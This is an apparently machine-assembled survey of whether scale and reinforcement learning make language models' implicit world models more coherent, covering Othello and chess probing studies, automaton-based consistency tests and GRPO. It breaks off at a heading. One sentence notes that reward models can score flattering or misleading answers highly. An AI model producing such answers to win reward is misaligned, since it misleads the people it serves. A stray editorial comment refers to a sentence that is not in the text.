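# Do Scale and Reinforcement Learning Make Language Models' Implicit World Models More Coherent?

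## What an implicit world model is, and what scale and reinforcement learning change

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a piece of text continues. In the first and largest stage of training, this is its only task. Yet a model trained only on lists of chess moves can develop, in its internal numbers, a record of where the pieces are. Researchers call this an implicit world model: a representation of a situation and its rules that a model learns without being given it or asked to form it.

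Coherence is the degree to which a model's representations and answers fit a single consistent world. A model can represent most of a game board correctly and still give answers that no single board would allow. Researchers disagree about whether coherence improves as models grow, or as developers train them to reason. Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

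### From text to probabilities

A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token on the list comes next. To produce text, software draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Tokens can also represent other things, such as parts of a chess move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) write each move as four tokens (the piece, the square it leaves, the square it reaches, and a flag for special cases such as castling). Their full list has 81 tokens.

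Most large language models are transformers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a transformer as a stack of layers that alternates attention blocks with feedforward blocks. The network first turns each token into a list of numbers. An attention block then computes, for each token, a weighted mix of information from other tokens' lists, while a feedforward block transforms each list separately. Both add their results to the existing list, so information from an early layer can survive to the last one. A final step then converts the list into probabilities for the next token.

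A network's parameters are the settings of its blocks. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers in the lists, which the network computes afresh for each input. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model, has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers and a list of 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*. That makes about 131,000 activations per token, counting only the list each layer outputs. Any representation the model has of a particular chess position is somewhere in its activations.

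### A walker on a line

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses a world that, unlike chess, is small enough to work through by hand. A walker moves along a line of up to five positions. In the five-position version, the walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves left, stays, or moves right. It cannot move left from position 1 or right from position 5. The "text" is a string of moves, each drawn at random from those legal at the time, and it never includes the positions.

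The state of a situation is the set of facts that determine what can happen next. Here the state is the walker's position, and how the walker got there makes no difference. A single rule gives the new state from the old state and the latest move. Liu and colleagues write this rule as qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where q is the state and σ is the move.

What does a model have to keep track of to predict the legal moves? An ideal predictor gives "stay" and "right" a probability of one half each at position 1, "left" and "stay" one half each at position 5, and every move one third in between. So for the very next move it would be enough to distinguish the left end, the right end and everything else. That does not stay enough for long. Suppose the walker is somewhere in the middle and moves left. Whether it has now reached the end depends on whether it was at 2 or at 3, and the model needs that distinction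 even though both positions allow exactly the same next moves. Two moves in the same direction bring the difference out:

| Position | Legal next moves | Left twice | Right twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stay, right | illegal | legal |
| 2 | left, stay, right | illegal | legal |
| 3 | left, stay, right | legal | legal |
| 4 | left, stay, right | legal | illegal |
| 5 | left, stay | legal | illegal |

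The position is 1 plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. A transformer does not have to go through the moves one at a time to calculate this, because attention can combine information from the whole sequence at once. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers are enough to track a walker on a line of any length, even in a harder version where the walker stays put if it hits a wall.

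A model can also look competent without having a world model. If it always ranked "stay" first, its top prediction would never be an illegal move, but it would not be tracking the walker's position. A model could also learn local rules, such as that a step left is always legal after a step right, or that a fifth step right is never legal after four in a row. A large collection of these rules would predict well on many histories without representing the walker's position. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* calls such collections "bags of heuristics". The extreme case is a lookup table. Li and colleagues point out that a table could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly, but that it would be unhelpful to credit it with a model of the game. A table for the walker would be infeasible, since there are more than 10⁴³ legal histories of a hundred moves.

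Li and colleagues therefore define a world model by what is inside the network rather than by how accurate its predictions are. A network contains a world model if some simple function, from a class fixed in advance, recovers the state from the activations. To exclude trivial cases, they call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function recovers the same state from the raw input, and "emergent" only if none recovers it from the output.

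The walker passes one of these tests, since its position can't be read from the output, which looks the same at 2, 3 and 4. It fails the other because the position is a plain sum of the moves in the input, so finding it inside a network would show little. The version with bumping fixes this, because left, left, right ends at position 2 while the sum gives 0. Toy worlds can be too easy in ways that aren't obvious without checking. Li and colleagues' definition also leaves out how actions affect the state, so it covers less than "a situation and its rules".

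The phrase "world model" probably more often refers to a network that engineers deliberately train to predict what will happen after a given action. A robot or software agent can then try out plans inside it before acting. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lists predictive models of dynamics, video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions jointly. *Quanta* traces the idea of a world model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads.

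*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes explicit world models, which simulate futures step by step, from implicit ones, whose knowledge is encoded in learned representations. A language model fine-tuned to simulate web pages for an agent is an explicit world model. Researchers have to establish that an implicit world model exists before they can ask how accurate it is, a step that a purpose-built simulator doesn't require. Explicit simulators are a separate subject.

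### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*.

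Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

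Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, but on examples that developers choose, typically a request followed by a good response. DeepSeek-V3's developers used about 1.5 million examples, a tiny amount of text compared with its pretraining corpus.

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on answers it generates itself. Each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences, though *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that flattering or misleading answers can get high scores from such models. Alternatively, a program can check whether a number matches the correct answer or whether code passes its tests. Rewards from such checks are the main way to train reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

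A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Here is one step of it. The question is where a walker ends up if it starts at position 1 and moves right, right, left, stay, right. The answer is 3. The model writes, say, four separate answers, each with its own chain of thought. A program compares the final number with 3 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose only one of the four is right. The average reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, and each answer gets an "advantage":

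advantage = (its reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

That gives +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then adjusts the parameters to make the right answer's tokens more likely and the wrong answers' tokens less likely, in proportion to these scores. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have scored only +0.58, so training reinforces a rare success more than a routine one. A cap limits how much any single update can gain from changing an answer's probability, and a penalty discourages large departures from a reference copy of the model.

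*DeepSeekMath* describes fine-tuning and GRPO with one formula, in which both adjust the log-probability of tokens. Fine-tuning gives each token of the chosen text a weight of 1, while GRPO weights the model's own tokens up or down according to the answer's score.

Real runs are larger, but their basic procedure is no more complicated. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by sampling 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step, for a total of 512 answers. They rewarded the model for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning separate from that answer. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

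Two limits of the method matter for coherence. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that GRPO gives every step of an answer the same credit. A chain of thought that misplaces the walker halfway and reaches 3 through a second mistake therefore gets as much reinforcement as one with no mistakes. And if all the sampled answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model gets no training signal, so it needs to succeed at least occasionally before this kind of training can help.

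Reasoning also lets a model keep the state in its own text as well as in its activations. Once it has written "now at 2", it can apply the rule once to that position instead of working out the position again from the full history. A reasoning model might therefore answer more consistently than its base model even if its activations represent the walker no better. People in the debate probably often confuse these two kinds of improvement.

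### Four questions about the same walker

<!-- Correction: delete the last sentence of the preceding paragraph ("I would expect this to be a frequent confusion..."). It breaks the third-person rule and has no source. -->

To test whether the activations contain the walker's position, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and outputs a position. They then test the probe on histories that were not in its training data. If it succeeds, the activations contain information about the position. The best-known studies of models trained on the board game Othello use this method.

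A model may represent the position without using it. Li and colleagues describe a network in which one part of the activations contains a world model but the later layers draw only on another part. To test whether a model uses the position, researchers make a causal intervention by editing the activations and observing how the output changes. If they change the represented position from 3 to 1, the probability of "left" should fall from a third to almost zero. If they change it from 3 to 2, the next prediction should stay the same, and the effect should appear only after one step left, when a second step left becomes illegal. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, also treat a causal role as part of what distinguishes a representation from a mere correlate.

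Agreement between histories can be tested from a model's behaviour alone, without examining the network's internals. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, so a model should allow the same continuations after each. "Right, right" ends at 3, so the model should also allow two steps left there, but not at 2. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built tests on this principle and applied them to models including transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. A lookup table could pass such tests without representing position internally.

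Another test, used in the 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues, measures transfer. We give each of the five positions an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few labelled histories, and check how it labels the rest. We then repeat this with different labellings. If the model generalises by position, it should always give the same label to histories that end in the same position, but often give different labels to histories that end in different positions. A model that grouped histories only by their legal next moves would tend to give the same label to histories ending in positions 2, 3 and 4.

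The evidence on scale differs between these four questions, partly because "scale" can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation used. With a fixed amount of computation, a larger model trains on fewer tokens. More parameters usually mean more activations, which gives the model more room to represent a position in a way that a probe could find, but does not ensure that later layers use that representation. More data includes more routes to the same position, so training has more chances to correct a model that treats those routes differently. Neither next-token loss nor a reward for correct answers measures transfer directly. Better probe results in larger models are therefore weak evidence about agreement or transfer, and each needs its own experiments.

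## State that can be read from a model: Othello and chess

Board games are convenient for testing whether a model's activations contain the state, because a simple program can compute the true position after every move. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess for this purpose. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, which has simpler rules. Its model, Othello-GPT, is still the best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce an implicit world model.

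In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose three squares in a row hold a black disc, a white disc and nothing. Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would have to trap a disc along another line to be legal. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, but the list of moves gives only the square each player filled, and a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

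Othello-GPT has eight layers, 512 activations per token at each layer, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that players can fill (the other four start occupied). Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because a model trained without any game that began with one particular opening move, which removed a quarter of the game tree, still made only 0.02% illegal predictions.

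### Training a probe

Li and colleagues trained probes that take the 512 activations at one layer after a move and predict whether a given square holds a black disc, a white disc or nothing. They used four fifths of the examples for training and the rest for testing.

A linear probe scores each of the three answers with a weighted sum of the activations and picks the answer with the highest score. A non-linear probe adds a layer of intermediate units, so it can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't.

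As a baseline, a probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Probes do better than that even on an untrained network, because random processing preserves some information about the moves. Linear probes had an error rate of 20.4% at best on the trained network, not far below the about 27% on the untrained one. The difference was large with non-linear probes, which after the seventh layer had an error rate of 26.2% on the untrained network and 1.7% on the trained one.

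*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that the non-linear probe may have computed the board itself rather than read it from the model. The same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, which partly addresses this concern. But training might only have arranged the information about the moves so that the probe could compute the board more easily.

Even a probe that recovered the board state perfectly wouldn't show that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare probing to reading a word from the ripples made by block letters thrown into a pond. The right apparatus might recover the word, but that wouldn't mean that the pond represents it. They list three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent something: it carries information about the thing, it influences behaviour in a way that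 matters for the task, and it can be wrong.

### Editing the board

For their causal intervention, Li and colleagues kept the trained probe's weights fixed and adjusted the model's activations step by step until the probe's output for one chosen square changed to a different colour. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, because later layers otherwise use information from before the edit and partly undo it.

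If the model uses the board, its predictions should now match the edited position. In the three-square example, changing the middle disc from white to black should make the move on the empty square less likely, unless another line still allows it. The researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the model's top predictions, and added the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing. Scored against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

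In a second set of 1,000 tests, which used boards that no legal game can reach, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is probably the paper's most impressive result, because the model can't have memorized replies to positions that no training game could have contained. Its later layers seem to apply something like the rules of Othello to whatever board the activations represent.

### Why "mine" and "yours" work better than "black" and "white"

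The linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes on the same model then classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% when the discs were labelled black or white.

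Suppose some weighted sum of activations is high when a square holds a disc of the player about to move. A high value then means black on Black's turns and white on White's. A linear probe for "black" would need reversed weights on every other move, but its weights are fixed. A non-linear probe can combine ownership with whose turn it is, so it succeeded even when squares were labelled black or white. The linear probe's 75% accuracy is also about what one would expect if it recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest, since 53% of squares are empty and half of the remaining 47% brings the total to 76.5%.

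The relative labels also suit the task because the rules are the same for both players. A network that represents "mine" and "yours" needs only one version of each rule, instead of one for each colour. Nanda and colleagues found that some attention heads, the separate units inside an attention block, draw only on the current player's moves or only on the opponent's.

A linear code also makes editing simpler. Each answer corresponds to a direction, a list of 512 weights. Adding a multiple of a square's "mine" direction to the activations changes the model's representation of that square to "mine". This one addition reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as much as the step-by-step method had.

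How much of a 99% score comes from the input itself? Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares a probe's score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict:

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

As a rough illustration, the floor can be the 76.5% from above, since the list of moves shows which squares are empty, and the ceiling can be 100%, since the moves determine the whole board. The 99.6% score for "mine" and "yours" then covers about 98% of the gap between floor and ceiling, while the 75% score for black and white is below the floor. A floor that used more of the input would be higher, which would reduce the 98%. Garg rechecked four well-known probing studies, including the Othello work, against a floor computed from the input text. Some of their claims held,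 but the text itself largely explained others.

Probes of the same network scored 75% or 99.6% depending on how the researcher described the board, so a negative probe result is rather weak evidence that a model lacks a representation.

### What more layers and parameters change

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models with one to eight layers. The smallest, with one layer and one attention head, predicted legal moves about 95% of the time, and larger models exceeded 99%. Probes recovered most of the board from the first layer, and did about equally well whether the model had one, four or eight layers. In the eight-layer model, their accuracy rose from 90.8% of squares after the first layer to 99.5% after the sixth.

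Depth did affect whether models used the board state that the probe decoded. The researchers took two possible moves from the same position and edited the activations after one move so that the probe decoded the board the other would have produced. The model's output changed accordingly in a model with four layers and one head, about as much as in the full eight-layer model, but not in one-layer models.

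The one-layer result may have a simple explanation. If the board becomes readable only after the last layer, no layer remains to turn it into legal moves, and the final conversion to probabilities is too simple to apply the rules. The eight-layer model is consistent with this, since edits worked best in its middle layers and had no effect in the last two, although probes there were still near their best. So the experiment better supports a claim about depth (a model needs layers to build the board and further layers to use it) than a claim about parameters in general.

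In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tested seven model families, from the smallest GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. They also trained small, medium and large versions within each family on 20,000 games. Larger versions predicted fewer illegal moves, especially on random games, though size helped less when a model had to produce two moves in a row.

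The pattern is less consistent across model families. After training on 20,000 random games, a GPT-2 trained from scratch made illegal predictions 26.8% of the time, while the three 7-billion-parameter models ranged from 34.4% to 37.8%. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters in LLaMA-2 and Mistral, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. With the full set of random games, every model's rate was below 0.1%, so on this measure extra parameters matter mainly when data is scarce.

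Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activations by finding the linear map that best turns one model's final-layer activations into another's. The average similarity after mapping ranged from 69% to 97%, which they regard as stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. That seems too generous, because two models that predict the same legal moves could have similar final layers for that reason alone, whether or not either represents the board.

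### What more games change

The amount of data had a larger and more regular effect. The table shows the percentage of predicted moves that were illegal for two of Yuan and Søgaard's models, both trained from scratch on random games.

| Training games | GPT-2, next move | GPT-2, two moves | Mistral, next move | Mistral, two moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.2 | 76.3 | 48.2 | 71.2 |
| 20,000 | 26.8 | 70.8 | 34.4 | 77.1 |
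| 200,000 | 13.6 | 43.6 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| 2 million | 10.4 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 26.4 |
| Full set (about 23.8 million) | below 0.1 | 5.2 | below 0.1 | 3.0 |

The error rates in the two-move columns are worryingly high. If a model made an error less than 0.1% of the time on each move, independently, it should get two moves in a row wrong less than 0.2% of the time. On the full set, the models' actual error rates were between 2.8% and 6.2%. Yuan and Søgaard attribute the difficulty to strategy and planning, but a model can produce two legal moves without any strategy. It does have to update the board after its own first move, and near-perfect next-move scores evidently don't guarantee that.

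Models that started from random parameters made 3.6% to 5.7% illegal predictions when trained on the full championship set of about 130,000 human games, compared with 13.6% to 21.2% when trained on 200,000 random games. Legal moves appear easier to predict in human play, presumably because people return to the same openings and kinds of position. Yet Li and colleagues found the board harder to read from their championship model, where the best non-linear probe had an error of 9.4%, compared with 1.7% for the model trained on random games. Their championship model also saw far fewer games, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the number of games from the effect of their kind. It does show that a model can make few illegal moves in familiar play and still represent the board poorly.

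Language pretraining mostly hurt performance in Yuan and Søgaard's next-move tests. Excluding the full set of random games, where every model's error rate was below 0.1%, the pretrained model did worse than the same model with random starting parameters in 38 of 49 comparisons. With 2,000 random games, for example, pretraining raised GPT-2's error rate from 49.2% to 74.4%. Mistral was an exception, doing better with pretraining in five of seven comparisons. The tokens in these tests stand for squares, not words, so the result is weak evidence about tasks where a model could use what it has read.

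### Chess

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the same methods to chess, a harder game, using games played by humans. He trained an 8-layer model with 25 million parameters and a 16-layer model with 50 million on 16 million online games, one character at a time. Linear probes, again using "mine" and "yours", classified each square as one of 13 possibilities (empty, or one of six pieces on either side). They classified 99.1% of squares correctly for the smaller model and 99.6% for the larger, compared with about 75% for untrained networks.

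Doubling the depth more than halved the error. But per-square accuracy is a lenient measure, because one misplaced piece can make the whole position wrong. If errors were independent across the 64 squares, the whole board would be correct 56% of the time at 99.1% accuracy per square and 77% of the time at 99.6%. Real errors probably cluster, so the true figures may well be higher.

To test whether the model uses its representation of the board, Karvonen picked a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the activations, leaving the written moves unchanged. Without the edit, about 41% of the model's moves were legal on a board without that piece, since the model usually tried to move it. With the edit, 90.4% of the smaller model's moves and 92.0% of the larger model's were legal on that board. The edits also made the positions of other pieces less distinct,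 so the directions for different squares are not fully separate.

Predicting human moves requires information about the player's skill as well as the board, because strong and weak players choose different moves from the same position. In the larger model, a linear probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed a "skill vector", the average difference between activations in games by strong and weak players, and added it to the model's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, this raised the larger model's win rate against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%. The model had probably been continuing the random openings with bad moves because such openings resemble bad play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill. Poor moves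 in an unusual position can therefore come from an accurate prediction of how weak players behave, as well as from a faulty representation of the board.

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, found much less evidence that chess models use the board. They trained 24 models of 86 million parameters each and had an opponent search for legal moves that would provoke an illegal reply. Training on more games made every kind of model less prone to illegal replies, but none was reliable. The model that looked best, trained on 16 million human games, was provoked into an illegal move in under 40% of games after familiar openings and in 86% after 60 random opening moves. The changes to the activations that would improve the board read by the probe were almost unrelated to those that would improve the predicted move.

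This doesn't necessarily contradict Karvonen. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and in Othello, edits to the last layers fail even when edits to the middle layers succeed. They also labelled pieces by colour rather than by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. Their evidence that the models break down in unfamiliar positions doesn't depend on the probes, so it is harder to dismiss.

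*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) presents a related benchmark of how well networks can track a chess position. Walker and Lyons trained networks on 10 million human games to output the complete position after every move, including details such as castling rights. The networks learn the state from labels, so they are not implicit world models. A prediction counts as correct only if all 75 parts of the state are right. The paper compares a transformer with three recurrent designs, which update a running memory one move at a time, at sizes from about 3 million to 43 million parameters.

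The recurrent designs were clearly better at the two smallest sizes. On human games the differences almost vanished with scale, and at the largest size every design was right at least 99.95% of the time. On random games of the same lengths, accuracy ranged from 96.6% to 99.0%. On random games at their natural, longer lengths, the best network was right about 80% of the time and one of the recurrent designs only 61.2%. Larger networks also did better on random games, so scale did help with the rules of chess. But tests on human games alone would have suggested that the problem was solved while the networks still made many errors on random games.

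### One board or many local rules?

Being able to read the board from a network doesn't show how the network computes it. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024) argue that Othello-GPT has many independent rules, each for a small part of the board, rather than a general procedure for trapping discs. They can't rule out that a compact procedure exists alongside these rules.

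Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite an example from this work. One neuron, a single unit in a feedforward block, roughly implements the rule that if a player has just filled A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 should be marked as that player's. This is often right, but the move on A4 might have been legal because of a different line. In that case, B4 and C4 need not have changed colour, and other neurons would have to correct the mistake.

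Singh and colleagues looked for such rules systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict when the neuron is active. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Replacing such neurons with their trees left the model's predictions mostly intact, while removing the neurons sharply reduced its performance.

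The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern applied, compared with 0.76% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. This difference is evidence that the rules describe what the neurons do. But the move kept more than 1% of its probability in over 90% of the positions where the pattern applied, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues suggest one possibility, circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move without using local rules.

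These findings are mostly compatible with a board representation. The decision trees use the contents of squares as inputs, and the neurons that apply rules for legal moves cluster in the sixth and seventh layers, after earlier layers have computed most of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) adds evidence that models represent the board separately from the rules. In models trained on games with different rules, directions from one game's probe could edit boards in the other game nearly as well as directions from that game's own probe. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) finds common structure among the directions for different squares, which would be surprising if the model encoded each square in an unrelated way.

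The accounts do conflict if "world model" means that the network represents the rules in a general form, and on that question the local-rules account has the better evidence. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, Othello-GPT often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, so it must have shortcuts that don't need the whole position. Editing the network's board representation still changed its late-game predictions, which suggests that it uses both the shortcuts and the board. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reasonably points out that a transformer can't apply one rule repeatedly in a loop, so a collection of local rules may be close to the best this architecture allows.

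Local rules can make a model less coherent because they fail inconsistently. They can be right for common patterns and wrong for rare ones, and two of them can disagree about the same square depending on which moves led there. A flawed general procedure would instead make the same error all over the board. Training on more games would produce more local rules and lower the average error, which fits the data results for both Othello and chess, but it would not turn the rules into a single procedure. The remaining errors barely affect a probe's average accuracy, so comparing different move histories that end in the same position is a more direct way to find them.

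## Agreement between histories: the automaton tests

Two histories lead to the same state if exactly the same things can happen after both. John Myhill and Anil Nerode turned this idea into a theorem in the late 1950s. Vafa and colleagues based their 2024 tests of language models on it. The tests work only if the researcher knows all the rules of the world being tested.

### States as groups of histories

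A deterministic finite automaton describes such a world with five parts. Q is a finite set of states, Σ is a finite list of tokens, δ gives the next state for each state and token, q₀ is the starting state, and F is the set of acceptable states. For the walker on a line, Q contains positions 1 to 5 and a sixth state, "reject". Σ contains left, stay and right, and q₀ is position 1. For example, δ(3, left) = 2 and δ(1, left) = reject. No token leads out of the reject state, and F contains the five positions, so a history is legal if it never enters the reject state.

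A model trained on legal histories never sees Q. The Myhill-Nerode theorem shows that the legal histories nevertheless determine what the states must be. Write L for the set of legal histories and s₁x for history s₁ followed by continuation x. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x ∈ L ⟺ s₂x ∈ L

According to the theorem, a finite automaton can describe L if and only if this relation sorts histories into finitely many groups, and the smallest such automaton has one state per group. *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with an automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. There are infinitely many strings but only two groups, even and odd, so two states are enough.

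So for any two states of the smallest automaton, at least one continuation is legal from one state and illegal from the other. That continuation may need to be longer than one token, as it does for the walker's positions 2 and 3.

### Why 99% accuracy can mean nothing

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers an automaton perfectly if and only if, after every legal history, it assigns positive probability to every legal next token and to no others. This holds because a continuation is legal when each of its tokens is legal after the ones before it, so a model that is always right about which next tokens are legal is also right about which sequences are.

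A model can be right about the next token almost always without being close to recovering the automaton. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into a grid with seven columns, continuing until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A column is a legal move until it is full, so the state is the number of discs in each column.

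Now take a "model" that gives each column a probability of 1/7 whatever has happened. If a column holds up to 1,000 discs, it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, and only one of those 1,001 possibilities makes it full. The share of states with no full column is

(1000 / 1001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

Every move is legal in all of these states, so the model's prediction can't be wrong. The model scores above 99% even though it contains no information about the board.

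### The two tests

A real model gives every token a nonzero probability, so the tests need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as accepted if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

They then look at the boundary between two states, which is the set of shortest continuations that are legal from the first and illegal from the second. For the walker at positions 3 and 2, "left, left" is on the boundary, and so is "stay, left, left". "Left, left, stay" is not, because the difference has already appeared after two moves. A model has its own boundary between two histories, made up of the shortest continuations it accepts after the first and rejects after the second. Two numbers compare the boundaries:

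- Recall is the share of continuations on the true boundary that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Precision is the share of continuations on the model's boundary that really are legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

The distinction test applies both measures to histories that end in different states. The compression test uses pairs of histories that end in the same state. These pairs have no true boundary, so a pair scores 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

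Neither test is of much use alone. The uniform Connect-4 model accepts every move after every history, so it gets a perfect compression score but a distinction recall of zero. A model that treated every history as a separate state could do well on distinction and badly on compression.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of a start, a destination, a list of compass directions and a token that marks the end. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

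They took start and end points from real taxi rides and built two datasets from them. The first has the shortest path for each ride (2.9 million routes, 120 million tokens). For the second, they imitated traffic by randomly lengthening streets before computing the shortest path (31 million routes, 1.7 billion tokens). A third dataset consists of random walks through the streets (91 million routes, 4.7 billion tokens). They trained transformers with 89.3 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and for each dataset they report results for the one that best predicted unseen routes.

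| Training routes | Parameters | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89.3 million | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.5 billion | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three models look excellent by the standards of the Othello and chess studies. Their top prediction is almost always a legal turn, and a linear probe usually finds the current intersection. The shortest-paths model found the shortest route for 97% of unseen pairs of start and destination, but it passed the compression test only a tenth of the time.

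The models in the table differ in size as well as data, so the table can't isolate the effect of size. The two large models make the best comparison because they have the same architecture. The noisy-paths model processed more tokens than the other (8.4 billion, counting repeated passes, against 4.7 billion) but scored 0.05 against 0.50, so the kind of route evidently matters a great deal. The noisy-paths model also has 17 times as many parameters as the shortest-paths model and 14 times as much data, but does no better on compression.

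Later reruns are consistent with these results. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a 12-layer model on the shortest paths for 30 passes and got a compression score of 0.108. They also trained models to predict several tokens ahead. Their best variant had a compression score of 0.143, but its distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285.

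Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained a narrower network on random walks for six passes through the data instead of one. They report compression scores of 0.65 for ordinary next-token training and 0.71 for a version that also learned to predict its own next activations, compared with the earlier 0.50. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, ran the original scoring code on the released models and got only 0.52 and 0.56, so most of the apparent gain probably comes from differences in scoring. They also got 0.52 for the original 1.5-billion-parameter model. The narrower network, which has as many layers but about a quarter of the width, matched that score with ordinary next-token training, though it had six times as much training.

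### How strict is the compression test?

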